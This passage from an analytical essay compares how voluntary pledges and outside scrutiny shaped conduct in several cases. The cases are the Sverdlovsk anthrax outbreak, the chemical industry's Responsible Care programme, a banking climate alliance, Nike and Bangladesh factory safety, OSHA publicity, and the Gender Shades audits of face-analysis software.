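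During the outbreak, the authorities had acted as if this explanation were true. They used posters and newspapers to warn residents about uninspected meat, and officials at roadside checkpoints seized and burned it. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had worked on the outbreak presented the official account in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 of which they attributed to eating contaminated meat, and 64 deaths.

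The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among the Americans who heard them. He and three other participants found the doctors' case plausible but wanted more evidence. Meselson had reason to be wary of accusations from Washington. The Reagan administration had said that "yellow rain" was a toxic weapon used by Soviet allies in Southeast Asia, and he had helped to show that samples of it were bee droppings. The newsletter that published Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* in 1988 called on both governments to open their declared biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists.

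Meselson had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk for years, and got there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes what his team found. Local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 of the dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. The researchers checked the names against gravestones and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They also visited relatives, friends and survivors to ask where each patient had been in the days before falling ill.

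They then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of the locations were in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther out along the same line, livestock had died in six villages. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along the strip for most of that day, and hardly ever during the rest of the month.

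Contaminated meat could not explain that pattern. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that Meselson called the result "definitive proof". It proved where the anthrax had come from but not what the laboratory had been doing, and officials there still said they had been working on a vaccine, which the treaty allowed. Evidence of the wider programme came mainly from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the programme was about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. A second defector, its deputy scientific head, confirmed this in 1992.

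In May that year a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the region at the time of the outbreak, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". A few months later, the head of the disarmament committee that Yeltsin had set up said he doubted this explanation.

### Whether insiders explain the difference

The comparison suggests that legal form mattered less than whether people inside the country could see a breach and had somebody to report it to. Two cases can't prove that, and secret weapons may be easier to hide than arrests. A prisoner's family knows that he is gone, but a laboratory making a weapon can look much like one making a vaccine, so monitors might have made little difference to the weapons ban.

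In Sverdlovsk, hundreds of doctors, relatives and neighbours knew about the deaths, and reports of them came out in less than a year. The cause took until the 1990s to establish. The government, the city and the treaty were the same for both, so the difference in timing came from what people could see. Witnesses also needed somewhere to publish what they knew. From 1990, after Gorbachev had loosened censorship, some of the doctors told Russian newspapers that they doubted the official story. When they treated the patients eleven years earlier, no Soviet newspaper would have printed their doubts.

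The Soviet human rights record helps test whether making a promise legally binding matters, since the Soviet Union had also ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights. From 1976 that treaty legally bound it to respect many of the freedoms promised at Helsinki, but the police still arrested Orlov. The covenant was of some use, because Charter 77 drew on it, but it had little effect until somebody invoked it. Inspectors can take the place of insiders. A 1987 treaty with the United States on medium-range missiles let each side's inspectors check the other's bases, and the Soviet Union had destroyed the banned missiles by mid-1991. But missiles are far easier to count than germs, and by then Gorbachev wanted to get rid of the missiles.

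Reporting a breach may not end it. The Helsinki groups reported abuses for years while the arrests continued, and Biopreparat continued after Pasechnik defected. Insiders can make a breach known, but other people must then impose consequences for it. Insiders are also easy to silence. The Soviet Union imprisoned them, and companies can try to silence them by the much milder means of a contract, as OpenAI later did with its exit agreements.

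## Two industry pledges: chemical safety and bank lending for climate

Economists have tested two industry pledges, one on chemical safety and one on lending and climate change, by comparing firms that signed with similar firms that did not. For the chemical pledge, they used the reports that US federal law has required from larger plants every year since 1987. These reports cover emissions of a long list of toxic chemicals, and plants must file them whether or not they have promised to cut emissions. For the lending pledge, they used European central banks' detailed registers of who lends to whom.

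### A promise made after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite American polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People living more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little about its own reputation while others kept having accidents.

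In October 1989 the US chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care, a programme that firms had to adopt to be members. The programme's six codes listed over 100 management practices in areas such as preventing pollution, protecting workers and preparing the surrounding community for an emergency.

The codes prescribed procedures and left the results to each company. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Similarly, the rules on accidents required managers to assess risks, write an emergency plan and train their staff, but not to install any particular technology or reach a set level of performance (Coglianese and Nash 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*).

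At first, each firm graded its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, with no outside check required. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by 2000, when King and Lenox published their study. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which stops rival companies from acting together to restrict competition, limits how far a trade association can punish its members.

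### Members and non-members compared

Andrew King (not Brayden King, who studies boycotts) and Michael Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. For each plant, they added up the releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its total was above or below their estimate of what a plant of its size in its branch of the industry would normally release.

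Members started out dirtier than this benchmark, and after 1990 they improved against it more slowly than non-members did. Their total emissions show a similar pattern. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction while improving less than its rivals.

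Selection effects could explain some of this, since firms chose whether to join. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms, such as the age of their equipment. For the benchmark scores, this comparison relied on only the few firms that joined or left after 1990, and the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. The gap in total emissions remained, because King and Lenox could compare members' emissions before and after the programme began. They were confident that members had not improved faster than non-members, but much less confident that joining had slowed their improvement.

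In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger wanted a better way to handle the selection problem, because firms might join precisely when they find pollution hard to cut. They looked for influences that pushed a company to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join. Its membership would also cover its plant in Louisiana, where nothing else had changed. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner, the programme is probably the cause.

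Without the correction, a draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that members' plants emitted roughly 20 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee than other plants. With it, the difference was 3 to 5 per cent, which could have been chance. The final version, published in 2013 with more plants, estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, at a time when the average plant was cutting it by 4 per cent a year. The estimates differ too much between versions to be a reliable measure of the harm, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

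The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not affect what it does in Louisiana. If Dow also took cleaner equipment to Louisiana, the programme would look more effective than it was, so this error could not explain why the study found no benefit.

### Weak members behind a shared label

King and Lenox suspected that some firms had joined for protection. Heavy polluters are likely to attract campaigners and lawsuits. Membership made them look like other firms and let them say, after an accident, that they had followed accepted industry practice. This protection works only while outsiders cannot tell which members are keeping their promises.

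Companies benefited from the label. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had set up its own programme. All members could share this protection, whether or not they had earned it. Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) added that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the effort to others. *Policing pollution*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study of Responsible Care, suggested that most firms may follow a code voluntarily only if someone enforces it against the minority who would otherwise take advantage.

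Relatively clean firms can also take advantage of membership by relaxing their efforts after they join. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft, membership was more likely to be associated with higher pollution at plants that had previously been relatively clean, while some of the dirtiest may have improved a little.

### What the auditors checked

In 2002 the association announced reforms, and its spokesman told The Duke Chronicle that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 independent auditors had to certify every member, with the first round due by the end of 2007. King and Lenox had recommended such outside checks.

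Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether the audits reduced emissions. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. This removes the effects of anything that affected the whole industry, such as a new regulation or a recession. They also corrected for firms' choice to join, much as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions.

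The most likely reason is that the auditors checked companies' management systems rather than their emissions. An earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues explains that certification showed a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but set no limit on emissions. In the invented example, by contrast, the meter in the dye works' outflow pipe measured the waste water itself. What auditors measure will matter just as much for the White House accord of 2026, in which AI companies promised to bring in outside auditors.

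The programme still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The 6 per cent is a before-and-after figure, and non-members' emissions may have fallen just as much.

Self-regulation has a better record in American nuclear power. King and Lenox cite research crediting the industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute dealt with fewer companies than Responsible Care did, and they competed less, but it also had a government regulator behind it. Twice it gave the regulator its private assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*,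 King names an outside threat and impartial checks as features of programmes that work. Certification gave Responsible Care impartial checks, but being refused a certificate is a much weaker threat than being ordered to shut down.

### The banks' climate pledge

In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with support from the United Nations. Members pledged to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set earlier targets, according to MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the economists who later tested the pledge. Net zero means putting no more greenhouse gas into the atmosphere than is taken out. The alliance became the banking arm of a wider group of financial firms formed for that year's climate summit in Glasgow. The wider group's members had total assets of $130 trillion, much of it in things like mortgages and government bonds.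 The Japan Times (2024) misreported this sum as money the group had vowed to put into cutting emissions and financing the energy transition.

A bank can carry out a climate pledge by lending less to polluters, lending more to renewable energy projects, or pressing its existing borrowers to cut their emissions. Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner (2024), in *Business as Usual*, looked for these changes in loan records from 19 European countries. The banks that signed tended to be the largest and those already most exposed to polluting industries. In the chemical industry, too, the signatories were not the cleanest firms. Signing improved a bank's ESG rating, a score that investors use to judge environmental and social conduct, whether or not the bank changed its lending.

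In the first version of the study, banks that had signed cut credit to the sectors they had chosen as priorities, but their lending and loan prices changed no differently from those of banks that had not signed. Without that comparison, the cuts would have looked like evidence that the banks had kept their promise. In the revised version, Sastry and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion, finding that members had neither reduced the supply of credit to their target sectors nor increased their financing of renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely than other companies to set climate targets or to reduce their verified emissions.

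Sastry and colleagues say their study had enough data to rule out even moderate-sized effects. "There's been more talk than action," one of them told MIT Sloan. However, the study appeared only three years after the alliance began, and many members' targets were for 2030. Banks may have planned to make most of the changes later, though few would remain members long enough to do so.

### Why the banks left

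Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. By 7 January 2025 Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had also left. Canada's largest banks soon followed. In April the remaining members relaxed the alliance's rule that their targets must be consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. In October 2025 the banks still in the alliance voted to close it and keep its guidance available for banks to use on their own.

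In public, the American banks said little about law or politics. They said they would pursue their climate goals independently and help their clients do the same. Barclays said the alliance could no longer support the bank's work because so many global banks had left.

Still, the banks faced a real legal risk. In 2022 a group of Republican state attorneys general had demanded documents from six large American banks about their part in the alliance. Texas law barred state business with financial firms that boycott fossil-fuel companies, and the state's attorney general was reviewing whether members had broken it. He ended his reviews of several banks after they left. Republicans in Congress also accused climate alliances in the financial industry of acting as cartels. Antitrust law had helped to keep the chemical makers' association from punishing its members, but for the banks, even a joint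 promise that nobody enforced might have broken that law.

Banks hurried to leave the pledge even though it had cost them little business. Their membership was public and their lending decisions mostly were not, so membership drew politicians' anger, just as it had earlier drawn investors' approval. Leaving may have changed the American banks' lending as little as joining did, but the study of European loans can't show whether that's true.

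### Pledging to forestall a law

An industry can also use a pledge to prevent a stricter law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett worked out when this is good for the public. They started from the fact that campaigning for a law is expensive, because people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. People won't do this if the law would add little to what companies already do.

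Some invented figures show how this works. A strict law would be worth 100 to the people living near a group of factories, and winning it would take time and money worth 30, so campaigning would leave them 70 better off. If the factories voluntarily make cuts worth 75 to the neighbours, the law would add only 25, which is less than the 30 they would spend on campaigning, so they don't campaign. Both sides are better off, because the neighbours gain 75 instead of 70 and the factories avoid the stricter law.

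The harder it is to campaign, the smaller the cuts the factories need to make. If campaigning cost the neighbours 90, cuts worth only 11 would be enough to keep them at home. The neighbours would still be slightly better off than if they had campaigned, but the factories would have avoided a campaign by making very small cuts.

The good result also depends on the neighbours knowing what the cuts are worth. If they believe the cuts are worth 75 when they are really worth 10, they have given up 70 and received 10. And if the legislature was going to act anyway, they would have had the full 100 without campaigning, so even an honest pledge worth 75 leaves them worse off for as long as it delays the law.

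The first of these dangers seems to apply to Responsible Care, because outsiders could learn little from its label about what a member was doing. According to a study of the association's once-confidential documents, cited by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, it did not succeed for long. Congress wrote accident prevention into the Clean Air Act in 1990, a year after the programme began. According to a draft by Vidovic and colleagues, the share of activities in the original codes that were covered by laws and regulations rose from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002. The programme may still have delayed or softened some of those laws, but nobody can observe which laws would have existed without it.

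It is even harder to tell whether the banks' pledge held back any law. *Rethinking Banking Engagement High Level Findings* (Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment, 2026) describes a workshop where some participants said that banks could not change the economy alone and that governments had to supply the incentives, for instance by pricing carbon. Participants also discussed how banks could show governments where clearer policy would reduce risk. A pledge can also give companies a reason to ask for regulation, because a law would bind competitors that never signed.

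### The case for pledges

Defenders can argue from the 2002 figures that the industry tried out practices voluntarily for a decade before the law made most of them compulsory for everyone. That would be a success even if members never outperformed non-members. But the sequence shows only that the codes came first, and regulators might have written the same rules after Bhopal without the industry's help.

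Pledges may also spread good practice, since members meet, compare methods and learn from the best. But firms don't always adopt a practice just because they hear about it. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes a project in which an environmental group helped Dow cut toxic emissions by 37 per cent and save $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms, and none accepted.

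*Walking the Talk?* (2025), a survey based on interviews with 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries, gives this argument more support. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices than those that had not, and the signatories' borrowers were more likely to make green investments. But banks that were already greener may have been more likely to sign, and the bankers were describing their own practices. Still, a pledge could matter more in a country where few people know how to assess a green loan.

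The strongest evidence for the defenders concerns accidents, the problem that prompted Responsible Care. The two economists who estimated that membership raised pollution also studied accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Using their main method, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Outside certification seems to have added little. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect at 1,136 facilities.

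Fewer accidents and more pollution could mean that managers attended to explosions at the expense of routine emissions, but neither study tested for that. A simpler explanation is that most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, while an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers. Managers therefore have good reason to use whatever advice the programme gives them on preventing explosions.

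## Publicity about dangerous workplaces: Nike, Bangladesh and American safety inspections

A chemical company loses a great deal when its own plant explodes, but a shoe brand loses much less when a foreign contractor's factory burns down, because it can place its next order elsewhere. Campaigners against sweatshops therefore tried to make bad conditions expensive for the brand by publicly linking it to them. Governments and auditors kept records on thousands of factories, so researchers can check what happened to pay and safety as well as what the brands announced.

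### Nike and its contractors

Around 1990, the American labour activist Jeff Ballinger was studying workers at Indonesian factories that made shoes for Nike. *Harper's* magazine published his short article about them in 1992, and CBS broadcast a report featuring him the next year. By 1994, *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and *Rolling Stone* had all criticised the company's labour practices. *Cicih Sukaesih's North America Nike Tour* describes how campaigners also arranged for Americans to hear from a worker who had lost her job at an Indonesian Nike factory after organising a strike for the minimum wage.

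Nike at first replied that it owned none of the factories and that conditions in them were the contractors' responsibility. In 1992 it issued a code of conduct telling contractors to obey local laws on pay, safety and other matters, but for years it did little to check that they complied. In November 1997 somebody leaked a report of an inspection by Ernst & Young, an accounting firm Nike had hired, which showed that workers at a shoe factory in Vietnam were breathing a toxic solvent at many times the legal limit. The following May Phil Knight, Nike's founder and chief executive, conceded that the public associated its products with slave wages, forced overtime and abuse. He promised a higher minimum age for workers, American air-quality standards in shoe factories and a role for outside groups in monitoring.

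### Higher pay in Indonesia

Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, tested whether the campaigns had helped Indonesian workers. They used an annual survey that is compulsory for manufacturers with more than 20 employees. Campaigners had concentrated on exporting or foreign-owned factories that made textiles, clothing or shoes, so Harrison and Scorse compared pay at those factories with pay elsewhere. Their earlier and plainer article, *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (2005), gives the average annual pay of unskilled workers, adjusted for inflation to 1996 dollars.

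| Factories | 1990 | 1996 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exporters of textiles, clothing and shoes | $623 | $886 | +$263 |
| Exporters in other industries | $824 | $905 | +$81 |
| Foreign-owned, textiles, clothing and shoes | $756 | $967 | +$211 |
| Foreign-owned, other industries | $1,517 | $1,618 | +$101 |
| Domestic, textiles, clothing and shoes | $459 | $613 | +$154 |
| Domestic, other industries | $483 | $661 | +$178 |

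Pay rose by 42 per cent at exporters in the industries that campaigners had targeted, and by 10 per cent at other exporters. Among foreign-owned factories, the gap between targeted and other industries was smaller and could have been due to chance. Domestic clothing and shoe factories, which had no foreign brand for campaigners to criticise, raised pay slightly less than other domestic firms.

Another kind of foreign pressure was pushing wages up. American groups had petitioned Washington to withdraw Indonesia's trade privileges because its government obstructed unions and strikes. The government made small concessions on unions, but its main response was to raise the minimum wage, which the petitions had not asked for. By 1996 the minimum wage could buy about twice as much as in 1990. That would have raised pay most in the industries that paid least, with or without a campaign against Nike.

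Harrison and Scorse therefore also compared factories within the targeted industries. At foreign-owned and exporting plants, real wages rose by 20 to 25 per cent more in the districts where activists had concentrated than elsewhere. Skilled workers in those districts gained nothing extra, so a local boom is an unlikely explanation. But Indonesian workers were also striking more often, partly because their government hesitated to suppress strikes while the US government was watching. The strikes may have produced some of the gain, although foreign scrutiny seems to have made it easier for workers to strike.

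Critics, including the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, had warned that higher labour costs could hurt the workers the campaigns were meant to help. The higher minimum wage seems to have reduced unskilled employment, by as much as 10 percentage points. The campaigns had no clear effect on the number of jobs, but the 2010 article found that targeted firms invested less and earned less profit, and that their smaller plants were more likely to close. *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, a 2004 draft, found that new jobs at the surviving plants made up for the jobs lost in those closures. The new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who had lost theirs.

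Nike could absorb the wage increase because factory labour made up only about 4 per cent of the cost of a ninety-dollar shoe, and demand was growing. A campaign against an industry with low profits and no famous brands might have led to more job losses. The wage comparison also stops in 1996, because the Asian financial crisis began the next year. By 2005 Nike was shifting production to other low-wage countries, including Vietnam and Cambodia, so the gains in Indonesia may have been temporary.

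### Audits of 800 suppliers

*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) reported much less encouraging results from Nike's own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005, the years after Knight's promises. Although Nike had 85 people working full-time on labour and environmental standards, conditions at most suppliers did not improve. Locke and colleagues concluded that monitoring alone had produced only limited results.

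Both findings can be true. One concerns unskilled pay in a single country while journalists were writing about its factories. The other covers many kinds of working conditions in dozens of countries, most of which got less attention. Wages are also easier to check. A worker knows what she earned last month and can compare it with the legal minimum and tell a union organiser or a reporter. Outsiders have more trouble finding out whether managers force people to work overtime or lock the fire exits, because a manager who knows an auditor is coming can unlock the doors, hide the real time sheets and coach staff on what to say.

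Staging an audit should make a factory look better, so it can't be the reason the scores failed to rise. If staging was common, true conditions were worse than the scores indicated. Staging also helps explain why the audits put so little pressure on suppliers, since a factory that can pass by rehearsing has less reason to pay for repairs. The Indonesian wage figures were probably more accurate, because factories reported them to the government's statistics agency rather than to Nike. In 1995 most domestic firms reported average pay below the legal minimum, so they were probably not inflating the figures to look good.

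Nike's buying practices may have been part of the problem, because suppliers have a reason to demand overtime when a brand changes an order late but keeps the delivery date. Locke and colleagues found that conditions improved significantly where Nike combined monitoring with help in scheduling work and raising quality. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) examined one such effort, in which Nike encouraged more than 300 of its clothing suppliers in 11 countries to adopt lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to reduce waste and defects. Violations of standards that mostly concerned pay and hours fell by 15 percentage points. Health and safety did not improve, perhaps because running a production line better does not fix hazards such as locked exits and cracked walls.

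### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed. The collapse killed 1,134 garment workers, according to the London School of Economics. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before, but managers ordered people back to work. Benetton denied buying from the factories until photographs showed its shirts in the rubble.

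Auditors had visited some of those factories but had not checked whether the building was sound, just as Responsible Care's auditors did not check a chemical plant's emissions. The Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group, claims that industry auditors had repeatedly inspected almost every garment factory in Bangladesh where a disaster killed many people. The group was a witness to one of the two agreements that followed, so it had an interest in showing that the old system had failed, but Rana Plaza supports its claim.

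H&M, Primark and other mainly European companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions in May 2013. They agreed to have independent engineers inspect their suppliers, to publish the results and to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. A union could take a company that broke the agreement to arbitration, and courts in the company's home country could enforce the decision. Companies could choose whether to sign, but once they signed, the Accord was no longer a voluntary commitment in the sense used here.

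Most large American retailers refused to sign the Bangladesh Accord, objecting to the legal liability and the open-ended cost. Walmart, Gap and others set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance also inspected factories and oversaw repairs, according to NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza*. But the companies ran it, and unions could not take a member to arbitration. Donaghey and Reinecke (2017), in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*, treat the Accord and the Alliance as examples of two models, one that gives workers' organisations a share of control and one that leaves control with the companies.

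The Accord's factories became much safer. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, reports that 969 of them had inadequate circuit breakers at the start, a common cause of fires, and that 82.8 per cent of these cases were fully repaired by March 2018. In 2013, 97 per cent of the factories had gates that could trap workers in a fire. By 2018, 96.5 per cent of factories had fixed this.

The Alliance's factories seem to have done about as well. When it closed at the end of 2018, the Alliance reported that they had completed 93 per cent of the required repairs. So the Accord's legal force can't be the main reason factory owners fixed their buildings. Both schemes gave owners a strong commercial reason to make repairs, because a factory that refused could lose every company in the scheme as a customer at once. The Accord cut off 109 factories this way. The Alliance may also have tried harder because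 a stricter rival was working in the same country and publishing its results.

Factories outside both schemes, which the Bangladeshi government was supposed to inspect, made slower progress. They are a poor comparison group, though, because many were small subcontractors with less money for repairs.

Arbitration mattered more for the brands than for the factories. In 2016 two international union federations brought cases in The Hague against two companies that had signed the Accord. They accused the companies of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and to ensure that suppliers could afford them. Both companies settled, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly towards repairs at more than 150 factories. The public never learned either company's name, so the unions obtained the money without public shaming. They could not have demanded it from an Alliance member.

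The settlement came to at most about $15,000 per factory, which would cover little of the work if a building needed new fire doors, sprinklers and stronger columns. NYU Stern's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017) argued that repairs would cost far more than the money committed, and that neither scheme firmly obliged brands to pay. The Accord required companies to agree on terms that made repairs affordable, but set no amount. An owner who could not raise the money risked losing his customers, and his workers risked losing their jobs. Meanwhile, the brands could tell shoppers that their suppliers were now safer.

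The Rana Plaza collapse, which killed more than a thousand people, also gave companies a much stronger reason to act than any ordinary campaign. Unions and campaigners had been proposing a binding safety agreement in Bangladesh since 2011, but only two companies had signed one before the collapse. Dozens signed within weeks of it. Public criticism may have determined what the companies signed, but most of them would not have signed without the disaster.

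### Press releases from the safety regulator

A rule at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allows a much cleaner test of publicity. In 2009 OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. The office covering Georgia was already doing this. On 16 April that year OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville $73,275, and the town's newspaper reported it the same day.

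In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the fact that publicity was almost random for workplaces near the threshold. A workplace with penalties of $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one with penalties of $39,000, but it is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA had not announced the threshold, so employers had no reason to aim just below it, and the penalties showed no sign of bunching there. Johnson could therefore compare the neighbours of workplaces just above the threshold with the neighbours of those just below it. If the two groups' later safety records differed, the publicity was probably the cause.

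Johnson's 2017 draft shows how he calculated the effect. Regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per visit at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of those above the threshold than at workplaces near those below it. Only about a quarter of these neighbourhoods had received an extra press release, so the effect of each release is found by dividing 0.45 by 0.26, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations per visit. Workplaces near those below the threshold averaged 2.36 violations, so a press release reduced violations by 73 per cent.

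The reduction was smaller over a wider area, at about 36 per cent within 10 kilometres and 30 per cent within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Johnson found no effect on nearby workplaces in other sectors, whose managers had less reason to read about a plant outside their own industry. To test whether the result could be due to chance, he also looked for changes at other penalty levels and found none.

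His evidence on injuries is weaker. In the draft, areas around workplaces above the threshold later had 0.13 fewer inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital, a drop of 47 per cent. If press releases caused all of this drop, dividing it by 0.26 as before would imply that each one prevented more serious accidents than these areas normally had. The true effect must be smaller, although accidents would be expected to fall if workplaces had really become safer.

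Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The draft gave a figure of at least 40, which he called a substantial underestimate because it left out workplaces more than five kilometres away and those that nobody later inspected. Press releases compare well partly because inspections are rare and their penalties small. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than one per cent of the workplaces they covered, and in the years Johnson studied the average inspection led to penalties of about $4,600.

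Bad publicity can cost far more than that. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

For most employers, though, the threat seems to have come from their own workers. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, workplaces improved only where unions were strong, and in those areas even employers without a union improved. Johnson argues that a press release helps workers demand safer conditions only if they have some bargaining power. This fits the earlier finding that foreign criticism of governments works better alongside pressure from other groups.

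The workplaces that OSHA named seem to have improved too, although Johnson called that result only suggestive in his draft because the sample was small. The stronger evidence, from workplaces that OSHA had not named, supports the human rights campaigners who argue that shaming can deter abuses before they begin. A similar question later arose about AI companies whose products the Gender Shades audit of face-analysis software had not tested. But Johnson's result doesn't show how well criticism works on its own, as when it comes from campaigners who have no power to enter a workplace or fine an employer. Every press release reported what inspectors had found using their legal power to enter the workplace, and employers who read it knew that the same inspectors could visit them. Workplaces below the threshold had also been inspected and fined, so Johnson measured what publicity adds to inspection.

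### Advertising good works

Companies facing a boycott usually have no inspector to worry about, and they can respond to critics by drawing attention to something else. The boycotted firms that McDonnell and King studied did this by advertising their good works in announcements the researchers call "prosocial claims".

Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* reports that boycotts and protests lead admired companies to increase their philanthropy by up to 30 per cent. But McDonnell and King counted press releases, and a company can issue more of those without giving more money. In the same article, McDonnell says that companies with good reputations respond defensively because they are afraid of losing their standing. The companies most sensitive to criticism may therefore also be the quickest to manage their image.

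A company can work on its image and also change its practices. In the 1990s, Nike spent heavily on public relations while pay at targeted Indonesian factories was rising, and its share of the world market for sports shoes and other footwear grew by almost half.

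## Published scores of AI products and companies

No government inspector checked face-analysis software before companies began selling it in the 2010s, but anyone could pay to use it and count its mistakes. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this for *Gender Shades*, a study published in February 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin tone. They then used products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii to classify each person as a man or a woman, a task on which random guessing would be wrong half the time. The products misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

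Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication, much as security researchers warn a software maker about a flaw before announcing it. This gave the companies time to start fixing the problems and preparing a public response before the paper named them.

### What the named companies did next

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products in August 2018, using the same photographs. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. IBM improved the least, and its new version still misclassified about 17 per cent of these women. Error rates across all the photographs also fell, by 5.72 to 8.3 points, so the companies had not simply shifted errors to other groups.

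Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller American firm, misclassified 22.50 per cent. These two companies did roughly as badly in 2018 as the companies in the first audit had done a year earlier, which counts against the idea that the whole industry was improving anyway.

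This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five companies, and the first round did not include Amazon or Kairos. If Amazon's error rate had been 50 per cent at that time, it would have improved by nearly 19 points without being named, more than IBM did. Regression to the mean is less of a concern here than with factory injuries, because both rounds used the same photographs and software's error rate on them doesn't vary by chance from year to year.

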